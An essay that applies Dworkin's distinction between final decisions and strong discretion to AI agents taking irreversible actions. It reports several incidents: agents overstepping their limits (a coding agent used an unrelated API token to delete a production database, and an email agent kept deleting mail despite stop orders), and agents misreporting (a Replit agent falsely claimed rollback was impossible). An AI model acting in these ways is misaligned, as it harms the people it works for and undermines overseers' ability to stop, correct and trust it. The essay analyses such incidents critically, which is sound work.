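# Unreviewable final decisions by AI agents: discretion in Dworkin's second sense

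## What does it mean to have discretion because no one can overrule you?

Someone who works under rules or orders has discretion when they are free to settle a matter themselves. In *The Model of Rules*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) separated three senses of the word. In the second, an official has discretion over a decision because no one else can review and reverse it. Rules, orders or principles still bind the official, and a decision that breaks them is bad but still stands. Dworkin wrote about judges, sergeants and umpires. AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to do things like run code, send messages or make payments, can now end up in the same position. If an agent deletes a database or sends money and no person can stop or reverse the action, the agent's decision is final, even if it went against its instructions.

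One such agent, Lobstar Wilde, gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token in February 2026. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, its builder, pashpashpash, recounts that he gave the agent a wallet with $50,000 in it, a Twitter account and access to trading protocols, and told it to be itself and have fun. A stranger then created a token in the agent's name and gave it five percent of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who begged in its replies. After a software error killed the session, a new one began without the information that the wallet already held a large stock of the token. The agent read its old logs, resumed the giveaways, and replied to a user who asked for 4 solana (about $320) for an uncle's tetanus treatment. It bought roughly $300 of tokens but checked the balance after the purchase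 instead of before, mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

The builder estimates that the tokens were worth about $450,000. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) puts their value at roughly $250,000 and their number at a thousand times what was intended. The price of a token that is a few days old changes a lot, so neither dollar figure deserves much weight.

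The transfer went out as a tool call. A language model produces text, and when that text includes a request naming a function and its inputs (send this many tokens to this address), ordinary software carries the request out. Developers can add a checkpoint before the software does so, where the agent must wait for a person's approval. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to set checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions; MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced IMDA's framework in January of that year. Nothing in the builder's account suggests that this transfer had a checkpoint. He was the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and he found out about the transfer when people began tagging him online. By then he could not recall the tokens. OECD's *AI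 Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the transfer as irreversible, though the recipient could have chosen to send the tokens back.

Cryptocurrency is an extreme case, but not the only one. CUInsight's *Fed finalizes rule to govern fund transfers over its FedNow Service* quotes the US Federal Reserve Board on the "irrevocable, real-time nature of instant payments" between ordinary banks. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) say the main risk of agent-made payments is letting adaptive systems make irreversible payments without proper controls, checks or accountability. They add that people typically still review and finalise purchases.

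The gift was "left to" Lobstar Wilde in three different senses, each of which applies to some degree. Its builder had told it to do as it liked. Assessing strangers' hard-luck stories took judgment. And nobody could change what the agent did with the tokens afterwards.

### The hole in the doughnut

Dworkin thinks it makes sense to speak of discretion only where someone has the job of making decisions under standards that a particular authority sets. A standard here can be any rule, principle, order or instruction by which one can judge a decision right or wrong. A sergeant under a lieutenant's orders has such a job, and so does a contest judge under the terms of the contest. Dworkin compares discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because there is a ring of restriction around it. On this account, it would be misleading to say that a man choosing his own breakfast either has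 discretion or lacks it.

Discretion is therefore relative to someone's standards, and an official may have discretion with respect to one authority but not another. This matters more than usual for AI agents, because several authorities tend to set standards for the same agent at once: the user, the company that deploys it, the developer of the underlying model, the payment network, and the law. A user who tells a shopping agent to buy whatever laptop it likes has set no standard about brands, but the company's spending cap and the card network's rules still apply to the purchase.

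Davidovic and Tourpe describe a software control that resembles Dworkin's ring. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for payments by agents, a digitally signed mandate states the scope, limits and conditions of what an agent may pay for, and a control layer rejects any instruction that falls outside the mandate. Unlike the standards in Dworkin's ring, which can bind someone who is able to break them, the control layer blocks breaches. Many agents work under both kinds of constraint, with a few hard limits in software and a much longer list of instructions that they are technically able to ignore.

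### Judgment, the last word, and freedom from standards

Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The order makes experience the criterion, but it can be hard to tell whether a man with ten quiet years has more of it than one with two years under fire. The sergeant has discretion in Dworkin's first sense because he can't apply the order mechanically. This discretion comes only from the difficulty of the standard, so the lieutenant can still review the list and strike out a name.

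Dworkin illustrates the second sense with an example from baseball. An umpire must decide whether the runner or the ball reached second base first. The standard is very plain, and applying it takes good eyesight more than wisdom. The decision is still at the second-base umpire's discretion if the head umpire has no power to substitute his own judgment when he disagrees.

A sergeant has discretion in the third sense, strong discretion, when he is ordered to pick any five men he chooses. The order sets only the number, so any five men he picks will satisfy it. Dworkin's other example is a judge at a dog show who may take the airedales before the boxers if the rules prescribe no order of events. People with strong discretion can still be criticized by ordinary standards of good sense and fairness, as the sergeant could be if he picked stupidly or out of malice.

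The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Dworkin on Hart's Model of Rules* label Dworkin's three senses of discretion as discretion as judgment, discretion as finality, and discretion as freedom from standards set by the authority that grants it.

Dworkin calls the first two senses weak, and the word can mislead. A weak sense of discretion may go with a great deal of power; the last word on a death sentence is still discretion in a weak sense. What is weak is the inference one can draw about the standards. To learn that the second-base umpire has the last word is to learn which official settles the question, and to learn nothing about what the rules require the answer to be. If the league gave the head umpire the power to correct the call tomorrow, the rule about runners and balls would read exactly as it does today. (H. L. A. Hart, the legal theorist whom Dworkin was criticising, had himself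 distinguished a final decision from an infallible one.)

Someone can also have strong discretion without having the last word. For example, a sergeant told to pick any five men has strong discretion even if his lieutenant keeps the power to replace one of them on a whim.

Lobstar Wilde's builder came close to granting the agent strong discretion. He had told it that he would provide whatever it wanted, and his account mentions no limit on gifts. If there was none, sending away all the tokens did not disobey him. It was still careless by the ordinary standard that a giver should know how much he is giving, and it missed the agent's own target of about $300. If the builder had also told the agent never to send anyone more than $500, the same transfer would have been a breach. It would have been just as final, though, because the rule could not have brought the tokens back. The rule would therefore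 have reduced the agent's strong discretion without changing its discretion in the second sense.

Requiring approval alone does the opposite. If the builder had kept the vague instructions but required his own consent to each transfer, the agent's decisions would no longer have been final, but it would have gained no standard for how much to give. People who argue about how much freedom to allow an agent often have only one of these changes in mind, and an argument for one does not by itself support the other.

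### An order to pick the men he "deemed most experienced"

Discretion in Dworkin's second sense, where no one can overrule the decision, is distinct from the need for judgment and from the absence of rules. In one of his examples, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to select the five men he "deemed most experienced", and adds that the sergeant has discretion to choose them. The addition cannot mean that the choice takes judgment, because "deemed" already implies that. Nor can it mean that the sergeant may take anyone, because he must still choose by experience. It can only mean that no one will review his list and change it. The same reasoning applies to Dworkin's other example, a boxing rule under which the referee awards the round to the more aggressive fighter and has discretion in selecting him.

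A sergeant who takes his five friends, knowing they are raw recruits, disobeys the order whether or not anyone can alter his list. This counts against the sceptic even if "deemed" makes the sergeant's honest opinion the whole test, so that a sincere but mistaken list fully complies. That is a plausible reading of the word, and it would mean the lieutenant has loosened the standard a little before he says anything about review.

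Instructions to AI agents could easily contain sentences like the lieutenant's. Suppose a company tells its customer-service agent to pay refunds on claims it judges valid, and adds that refunds are at its discretion. On Dworkin's reading, this means that no one at the company will overrule a refund the agent has granted, but the agent must still grant refunds only for claims it judges valid. Someone who took "discretion" in the strong sense would conclude that the agent may refund anybody. That misunderstanding could be expensive, and the company could prevent it by adding a sentence that says which sense it means.

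### The parts of the definition

In Dworkin's wording, an official with discretion in the second sense has final authority to make a decision and cannot be "reviewed and reversed by any ...". That phrase contains several conditions, and some can hold without the others.

*Final authority* sounds like an entitlement, and in baseball it is one, because the rules give the call to the second-base umpire. Nobody gave Lobstar Wilde a comparable right to have its mistakes respected. Its builder just had no way to get the tokens back, and whether being unable to undo an act amounts to having no right to undo it is a separate question.

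The phrase *reviewed and reversed* names two powers. To review a decision is to examine someone else's decision before or after it takes effect. To reverse it is to replace it or restore the earlier state. The builder of Lobstar Wilde reviewed the transfer thoroughly. He traced it to a tool name longer than 200 characters, which crashed the session, and to a routine for saving important facts, which never ran because it did not cover that kind of crash. His review did not return any tokens. Similarly, an auditor who reads every payment log the next morning cannot reverse payments that have already settled, so the agent under audit keeps its discretion in the second sense. A checkpoint removes that discretion if the person reviewing the decision can refuse it before it takes effect.

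Dworkin's phrase *any other official* means that a decision can be final even if its maker can change it or spectators object to it. An umpire who changes his own call still has final authority, and so does an agent that cancels its own scheduled payment when no person could have cancelled it. Thousands of people on Twitter passed judgment on Lobstar Wilde's mistake within the hour, but none of them had the authority to correct it. Who counts as an official around an AI agent is less clear, and Dworkin had no reason to ask because he was writing about courts and ball games. A manager with a veto plainly counts, and a second AI system with a veto might. A fixed rule that blocks payments above a limit is harder to classify, because it applies a standard without anyone examining the particular decision.

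The last condition is a setting in which, Dworkin says, officials form a hierarchy but the pattern of authority differs from one class of decision to the next. The head umpire outranks the second-base umpire but cannot overrule this call. So an official can have the last word on one kind of decision but not on another. Similarly, an agent might settle a $20 purchase on its own but need approval for one of $2,000. Davidovic and Tourpe list tiered arrangements for human involvement among the measures that firms are developing, and IMDA's checkpoints also sort actions by kind. Calling an agent "autonomous", or saying that it has "a human in the loop", doesn't specify which decisions are meant.

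Lobstar Wilde's short history shows how quickly the pattern can shift. For weeks its builder let it read and write but gave it no access to money and let it talk only to him. Then, in a single week, he gave it the wallet, the trading tools and the Twitter account. He remained the agent's principal and could still end a session and start another, but he no longer had the final say over where the tokens went.

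## Can a decision that no one can overrule still be wrong?

An umpire who calls a runner out by mistake seems to have made a wrong call even if nobody can change it. Some legal theorists have denied that the highest courts can be wrong in this way. They point out that a supreme court has the last word on what the law is, and that once it has ruled, saying it got the law wrong changes nobody's rights or duties. On their view, the law is whatever the court says it is, and rules do not bind the court at all. If that argument works, it may also apply to AI agents. Instructions about payments would not bind an agent whose payments nobody can recall, because pointing out a breach would not bring the money back.

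The best-known reply to the argument is in Hart's "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart finds the sceptic's idea in Bishop Hoadly's remark that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the true lawgiver, not the person who first wrote it.

### The scorer

Hart imagines a game with no official scorer. The players keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule to what happens on the field. They mostly agree but sometimes quarrel, so they appoint a scorer and make his rulings final. After that, "the score is what the scorer says it is", in the sense that the players' own tallies no longer affect the result. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as he can. He may fail in that duty because he makes an honest mistake, is drunk, or cheats, and he may record a run when the batsman never moved. The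 players accept that risk so that they can settle disputes quickly.

Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses to apply. People might enjoy it if the scorer were fairly consistent, but it would be a different game. His rulings could be neither right nor wrong, because there would be no other rule to judge them by.

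The two games differ in what a player is doing when he says that his side has scored three runs. In scorer's discretion he can only be predicting what the scorer will announce, whereas in the ordinary game he is applying the rule to what happened, as the scorer does, except that his result is unofficial. If the scorer then records two runs, it would be absurd to say that the player had made a bad prediction. Likewise, a user who complains that her AI shopping agent went over its spending cap is applying the cap to the purchase, not guessing what the agent will do. Her complaint makes just as much sense if the shop refuses to take the goods back.

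Hart says that a few bad rulings don't change the game, but that if the scorer keeps ignoring the scoring rule and everyone goes along with it, they are now playing a different game, "scorer's discretion." So a standard can bind someone with the final say only as long as people go on treating it as a standard, by citing it and criticizing those who break it. A company that never objects when its agent ignores the written refund policy may have given up the policy without noticing.

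Adding another level of appeal would not solve the problem, because the appeals have to stop with somebody, and that person can also make mistakes. Any system with a last appeal will therefore produce some decisions that are wrong and final.

Dworkin answered the sceptic more briefly in *The Model of Rules*. He wrote that some people argue that judges always have discretion, even when a clear rule applies, because judges are the final arbiters of the law. He replied that this uses "discretion" in the second sense. The argument shows only that the highest court has the last word, but the sceptic needs to show that it has strong discretion.

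In his concurrence in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), Justice Robert Jackson admitted that the Supreme Court makes mistakes that no one is in a position to correct officially. He wrote that a super-Supreme Court, if there were one, would reverse a substantial share of his own Court's reversals of state courts. He then wrote one of the most famous sentences in American law, which Simple Justice's *The Limits of Infallibility* (2016) quotes. It says that the justices are not final because they are infallible, but "infallible only because we are final". Taken literally, the second half supports the sceptic and contradicts Hart, because it treats the lack of a higher court as a guarantee of being right. Jackson can hardly have meant that, since he had just said that many of the Court's decisions would be reversed if a higher court existed.

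Calling the Supreme Court's constitutional decisions "final" may be an exaggeration. *The Claim of Judicial Finality* uses more than two centuries of history to argue that they are less final than justices and scholars claim, partly because the Court gets things wrong.

### Can it be correct to do what is incorrect?

Kristan (2016), in *V kakšnem smislu so dokončne sodne odločbe lahko pravno zmotne* (roughly, "In what sense can final court decisions be legally mistaken"), argues that Hart's position leads to a contradiction. Suppose that:

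1. some final court decision is legally wrong, and
2. it is legally correct to carry out final court decisions.

If a final decision could be legally wrong, it would be legally correct to do what is legally incorrect. Kristan compares this to Bertrand Russell's puzzle about a barber who shaves all and only the people who do not shave themselves. If the barber shaves himself, then he doesn't, and if he doesn't, then he does, so no such barber can exist. By the same reasoning, no final decision can be legally wrong.

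Kristan considers several ways out and rejects them all. The first is to give up the second assumption, but that would confine the theory to legal systems without final decisions, where the first assumption would apply to nothing. The second is to say that the broken rule applied to judges, whereas the duty to comply falls on private individuals. Kristan answers that officials have to comply too. The third is to say that the decision is wrong if we consider every rule except the one that requires compliance. He replies that the decision is then not wrong when we consider all the rules. The last is to treat the problem as an ordinary conflict between two rules, in which the higher-ranking rule wins. The rule requiring compliance has constitutional rank, so the final decision prevails over any lower rule. If the broken rule is also constitutional, the courts resolve the conflict by interpretation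 in a final decision, which again prevails.

The reply about judges and individuals is stronger if it separates acts instead of people. Suppose a court orders Ann to pay Ben $1,000 that she never owed him. The court was wrong to order the payment, but Ann is right to pay and an official is right to collect the money, because the order now requires it. The judge may even have to enforce his own mistaken order. He will then have acted incorrectly in issuing the order and correctly in enforcing it, and no single act is both correct and incorrect.

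If a court convicts an innocent man and the law forbids jailing the innocent, the jailer faces a real conflict between that law and his duty to comply with the court's decision. Kristan is probably right that the duty to comply takes priority, but that only settles what the jailer should do. The judge had no final decision to comply with when he was deciding on the verdict, so the duty to comply cannot have made his verdict correct.

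*Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper on legal argument, reaches a similar result by examining what a judge does when saying "guilty". The judge declares the defendant guilty, which ends the dispute between the parties and makes the defendant guilty for official purposes. The judge also asserts that the defendant is guilty according to the facts and the law, and defends this with reasons. The declaration can take effect even if the assertion is false. This fits what courts do, since judges would not need to defend their verdicts if giving a verdict made it correct.

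Lenta and Beck (2006) describe a similar split in the laws of cricket in *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence*. If the fielding side does not appeal, a batsman who is in fact out is officially "not out". The umpire makes no mistake in that case, but it shows that an official status can differ from the fact behind it without contradiction.

Kristan's later paper, *Another way to meet Hart's challenge* (2018), proposes that we stop calling final decisions legally wrong. On his account, every judicial decision purports to agree with the authoritative legal sources, and a critic of a final decision challenges that presupposition rather than proving a legal error. This seems to be a smaller change than it sounds, because the critic still compares the decision with the sources and finds a mismatch, and that comparison is most of what Hart wanted to protect.

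Kristan's paradox also depends on a rule that people must carry out the final decision. Nobody had a duty to carry out Lobstar Wilde's transfer or to treat it as correct. So even if Kristan is right about courts, his argument gives no reason to doubt that an agent's irreversible decision can be a mistake.

Hart's reply is weakest where the rule gives no clear answer. He accepts that courts make law at the margins of rules. Shiner (2011) explains in *Hart on Judicial Discretion* that Hart claims only that this lawmaking falls short of scorer's discretion. Bisogni (2015) objects that Hart's picture of how judges apply the law is still too declarative, as if they mainly reported answers that were already there. According to Kristan and Vignolo (2017), in *Assessment Sensitivity in Legal Discourse*, many legal theorists believe that, at least in hard cases, the final adjudicator's interpretation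 helps to constitute the norm that the court applies. If these theorists are right, the final adjudicator may have nothing to get wrong in some hard cases. An agent told to refund "reasonable" claims clearly breaks that instruction if it refunds a claim it knows to be forged, but its decisions on some borderline claims will be hard to call either right or wrong.

### A limited right to be wrong

American appeal courts often deal with mistakes that are protected from reversal. In *Appellate Review of Trial Court Discretion*, a talk to federal appellate judges, the Columbia law professor Rosenberg (1975) recalls a 1923 Delaware ruling that a trial judge's exercise of discretion may be erroneous and still be legal. This sounds like Kristan's paradox, and Rosenberg explains it by distinguishing two kinds of discretion.

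Primary discretion, which is "decision-liberating", exists where no legal rule constrains the choice, as when a jury has no standards for choosing between life imprisonment and death. Secondary discretion, which is "review-limiting", shields a trial judge's ruling from the appeal court and so gives the judge "a limited right to be wrong". The ruling described in the Delaware formula can be wrong by the appeal court's standards and still be legal in the sense that the appeal court will leave it in place.

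Christie (1986), in *An Essay on Discretion*, compares Rosenberg's distinction between primary and secondary discretion with Dworkin's account. He finds that secondary discretion looks very much like Dworkin's second sense, and primary discretion like the strong sense. Rosenberg says that people have called primary discretion "umpire's discretion", which can be confusing because Dworkin uses an umpire to illustrate the second sense. Rosenberg has no separate category for Dworkin's first sense, in which applying a standard takes judgment. He also treats finality as a matter of degree, which Dworkin's definition does not.

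In *Skidmore v. Baltimore & Ohio Railway* (1948), for example, all three appeal judges thought that the trial judge should have asked the jury for special verdicts, but they upheld his refusal. In another of Rosenberg's cases, the plaintiff had lost an eye. During the closing arguments, a blind man with a white cane came into the courtroom, whispered something to the plaintiff's lawyer and left. The lawyer then reminded the jury that his client would be totally blind if he lost the other eye. The trial judge refused to declare a mistrial. Appeal courts usually defer to trial judges on such motions, but this one reversed him.

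*Skidmore* also shows that the two kinds of discretion can be hard to tell apart. The appeal court wrote that a trial judge does not err in refusing special verdicts "for any reason or no reason whatever". If any reason will do, it is hard to see what standard the judge could have broken. Christie imagines a cynic who says there is never a practical difference between being free to decide as you like and having your wrong decisions enforced. Christie concedes that the two merge in borderline cases. But he answers that people can call a decision wrong only if it was made under secondary discretion, though they can call any decision stupid or impractical.

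Rosenberg's example, which Christie retells, suggests that the difference also has practical effects. In the 1940 football game between Cornell and Dartmouth, a confused official gave Cornell a fifth down, one more than the rules allow, and Cornell used it to score and win. Everyone agreed that the official was wrong, but no one had the power to correct him. Cornell later conceded the game voluntarily. If the rules had let officials grant as many downs as they pleased, the fifth down would not have been a mistake, and Cornell would have had no reason to concede.

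The difference would also matter to a company whose agent pays an unrecoverable refund on a forged claim. If the instructions ruled out paying forged claims, the company should look for a fault in the agent. If they allowed the agent to refund anyone, the agent followed them, and the company should rewrite them.

### Second base since 2014

In 2014 Major League Baseball expanded video replay to cover most calls like the one at second base in Dworkin's example. A team can now challenge the call, and replay officials can overturn it. The second-base umpire lost the final say, but a runner who has to advance to second is still out if a fielder holding the ball touches the base first. An umpire who got the same play wrong in 2013 and again in 2014 was equally wrong both times, although only the second mistake could be corrected on replay.

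Baseball still has final decisions, because the replay officials now have the last word. They overturn a call only on clear and convincing evidence, which gives the umpire some protection on very close plays. Cricket has split up a single decision in a similar way. A batsman is out caught if a fielder catches the ball off his bat before it touches the ground. Lenta and Beck report that in 2006 umpires could get help from replays on whether the ball had touched the ground, but not whether it had touched the bat.

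A new form of review sometimes brings a new standard with it. Since the 2026 season, major-league players have been able to challenge ball and strike calls, and a camera-tracking system settles the challenge. The system needs a strike zone that it can compute, so the league also defined one from the batter's height. It differs slightly from the zone umpires had judged by landmarks on the body, such as the knees.

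Reviewers can also change a standard case by case. Rosenberg describes an Iowa trial in which the defendant, who ran the county poor farm, showed a juror around the farm during the midday recess and gave him lunch. The trial judge investigated, concluded that the visit had not influenced the jury, and let the verdict for the defendant stand. The state supreme court ordered a new trial because the visit still looked bad. Rosenberg says this created a rule of law that such a verdict could not stand. He compares the trial judge's discretion to a pasture and the new rule to a fence around one corner of it. A manager who keeps overturning an agent's refunds for the same reason may similarly create a new refund rule.

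Review and standards can vary separately, so an agent can be in any of four positions. In the table, "standards" means those the company has set on the particular issue. The agents in the bottom row must still stay within a $20 budget, but the company has left the choice of gift or charity entirely to them.

| | Someone can review and reverse the decision | No one can review and reverse the decision |
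|---|---|---|
| **Standards bind the agent** | An agent may refund only valid claims, and a manager can refuse each refund before the money leaves. | An agent may refund only valid claims, but it pays instantly and nobody can recall the money. A refund on a forged claim is wrong, and it stands. |
| **No standard binds the agent on this issue** | An agent may choose any $20 gift for a customer, and a manager can swap the gift before it ships. | An agent may give $20 to any charity it likes, and nobody can stop the donation or get it back. |

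## Is an irreversible action by an AI agent a final decision in Dworkin's sense?

The rules bar Dworkin's head umpire from changing the call at second base, but he could still physically walk over and signal "safe". Lobstar Wilde's builder had no way to take the tokens back, even though no rule forbade it.

Dworkin's definition could cover two kinds of finality, since "cannot be reversed" may mean that nobody is allowed to reverse the decision, which makes it final by rule, or that nobody is able to, which makes it final in fact. His examples, like the umpire's call, are all final by rule, because an order or a rulebook gives the official the last word even if someone else has the means to reverse the decision. Worries about AI agents are mostly about outcomes that are final in fact, such as lost files and settled payments, which nobody can reverse even if they are entitled to.

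Undoing a decision requires both the right and the means to undo it. One person may have both, or two people may cooperate, one with the right and the other with the means.

### Deleted logs and a photography contest

Suppose an agent proposes to delete five years of server logs and has to wait for a manager's approval. She reads the proposal and agrees, the agent deletes the logs, and no copy exists anywhere. The deletion is completely irreversible, but the agent didn't have the final say on it, because the manager could have refused. An act can therefore be irreversible without being a final decision by the agent. (The manager may have settled less than she thought. If she approved the deletion of "old logs" and left the agent to work out which ones were old, the agent had the last word on that.)

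A decision can also be final even if it is easy to undo. Suppose a town holds a contest for photographs of its own streets, has an agent choose the winner, and states in the terms that nobody may change the agent's choice. The winner's name is stored in a spreadsheet that any clerk at the town hall could edit, but no clerk is allowed to change the name. If the agent picks a photograph of a different town, it has broken the terms of the contest, but its choice still stands.

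So to decide whether an act is final in Dworkin's sense, one has to ask whether it can be undone, who could have refused it beforehand, and who is allowed to change it afterwards. These questions can be hard to answer in a real incident, partly because the people involved may not know what they can undo.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that held its customers' data. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder described the incident on X the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

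According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers can try changes safely. It ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. To do that it needed a token, which works like a key, for Railway's API, the channel through which other programs send Railway commands. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single command, volumeDelete, and Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

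Much of this rests on Crane's word. Railway's own account, published four days later (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), confirms what Railway could see. The command carried a valid token with access to the customer's whole account, and the API treated it like any other valid command. Railway probably had to rely on Crane for what the agent was working on and what instructions it had. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement.

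Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to a single project, but concedes that Railway made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that Crane replied "Didn't give it access, it found it" when people on social media said he had given the agent too much access.

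#### The instruction and the "confession"

Press reports often repeat Crane's claim that the agent broke explicit safety rules. His post details only one of those rules, which comes from the agent's own reply to him and forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code. A command to a hosting company's API is not a git command, so the agent may not have broken that rule as worded. Crane says PocketOS also had its own project rules, one of which was apparently a rude instruction never to guess.

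The deletion was wrong even if the git rule didn't cover it. An agent with a small job in staging shouldn't look for a key in an unrelated file and use it to delete storage that nobody asked it to touch, whether or not a special rule forbids this. The purpose of the git rule supports the same conclusion, since whoever wrote it clearly wanted the agent to ask before destroying things.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, and some experts read it the same way. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the head of a security company calls the explanation "revealing" because the agent said it had guessed and bypassed explicit rules.

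This is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that they can be sycophantic. By the time Crane asked, that conversation presumably included the instructions, the command and an angry question. A model could use that material to write an accurate list of broken rules without any record of what led to the command. The claim about guessing may be true, but the model could have produced the same sentence if it were false. Anything the agent wrote before it sent the command would be better evidence, but Crane's post doesn't quote any of it.

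The agent also wrote that deleting a database volume is "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", which turned out to be wrong in this case.

#### Final for the customer

On the day of the incident, when a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway's account-management website, Railway waited 48 hours before removing the data, and the customer could cancel in the meantime. When a customer used the API, Railway deleted the volume at once and gave the customer no way to undo it. Crane says that he contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes, so he could have cancelled the deletion that afternoon if the agent had used the dashboard.

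Instead, he thought he had lost three months of data. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the newest copy he could find elsewhere was three months old. He wrote that after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

Railway recovered the data that weekend. It keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, and Abdelwahab explains that the API deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. He writes that PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete.

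The two companies' accounts of the timing are harder to reconcile. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane agreed, and said that Cooper had stepped in as soon as he found out. But Crane's original post quotes a public reply from Cooper soon after the deletion, and later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. Most likely, the 30 minutes began with a private conversation on the Sunday. If so, the restoration took about half an hour, but PocketOS had waited about two days for it to begin.

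The deletion was final in fact for PocketOS acting alone, but not for PocketOS and Railway together, who reversed it. Crane was entitled to have his data back but could not restore it himself. Railway could, but presumably was not entitled to restore a customer's deleted data unless the customer wanted it. An agent's act can easily be final for the customer and not for the provider, because the customer sees only the controls that the provider has chosen to offer.

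So finality can also depend on how hard the provider tries to recover the data. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked whether Railway had any backup, even one from its own infrastructure (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*). A Railway employee answered that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee did not mention disaster backups. The thread ends there, and a bot later marked it as solved. Crane's post, by contrast, had millions of views. Perhaps no usable copy of the other customer's volume existed, but if one did, the loss became final because nobody looked for it.

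Some of the damage at PocketOS was final in the sense that no one could reverse it. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Getting the database back on Sunday couldn't undo that disruption.

#### The same rule with a 48-hour undo

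Railway then announced in *Changelog #0288* that volume deletions through the API would wait 48 hours, as they already did through the dashboard. If an agent sent the same command under the same instructions today, the customer could cancel the deletion.

The change affected only whether such a deletion is final, as replay did for umpires' calls at second base. The deletion is no more acceptable than before. Nobody had asked for it in April, and an agent that did it again would break the same standards.

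Instructions that mention irreversibility are an exception. Suppose a company tells its agent never to take an irreversible action without permission. Before Railway's change, that instruction clearly covered deleting a volume through the API. Now it arguably doesn't, because the customer has two days to cancel the deletion. A company that wants its agent to leave production data alone should therefore say that, because what counts as "irreversible" depends on the hosting company's current software. The git rule has less of this problem because it says "destructive" as well as "irreversible".

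### An inbox and a false report

PocketOS had no checkpoint that covered the deletion. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, did ask for one. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her email. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can continue. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

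The agent then began clearing out Yue's inbox. Her screenshots show her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, telling it at 6:01 not to do that, and ordering it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. It kept going. One of its commands included a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

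By rule, Yue had reserved every one of these decisions for herself. But she had done so only in a sentence in a chat, and no other software held the commands back until she approved them. Once that sentence was gone, she still had the right to decide, but she could exercise it only by stopping the agent before it acted.

Yue may have had an easier way to stop the agent. PC Gamer reports that another user told her that the single word "stop" makes OpenClaw abort its current task. She had sent longer messages, such as "Stop don't do anything". The emails may also have been recoverable, since email services commonly keep deleted messages in the trash for a while. If both are true, the agent's actions could have been interrupted and reversed throughout, but Yue still didn't manage to interrupt them in time. The story rests on her own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer wondered whether it was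 real.

In the Replit incident of July 2025, an AI agent wrongly told a user that the damage it had done could not be reversed. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with the agent, which was made by the company Replit. On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted a live database. Tom's Hardware reports that he asked the agent whether it had done so "without permission during a code and action freeze". In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He then added that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. The engineer Vanlightly also says that Lemkin went against the agent's advice and recovered his data.

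Some news coverage repeated the mistake. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* states that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, then reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. Lemkin's later post is better evidence than the agent's statement or the article. Masad called the deletion unacceptable, and Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's new safeguards included better rollback and automatic separation of development and production databases.

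Lemkin's database could always be recovered, so its deletion was not in fact final. But if he had believed the agent's claim that rollback was impossible, he might have given up, and the deletion would have been permanent anyway. An agent that reports on its own mistakes can influence whether anyone corrects them. Its claim that an action can't be undone deserves as much doubt as its explanation of why it took that action. The PocketOS agent was also too pessimistic about what it had done, as the hosting company's staff showed about two days later.

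### Did anyone give the agent the last word?

None of these three agents had permission to do what it did, so it is doubtful whether they had discretion at all. The answer depends on how literally one takes Dworkin's talk of authority.

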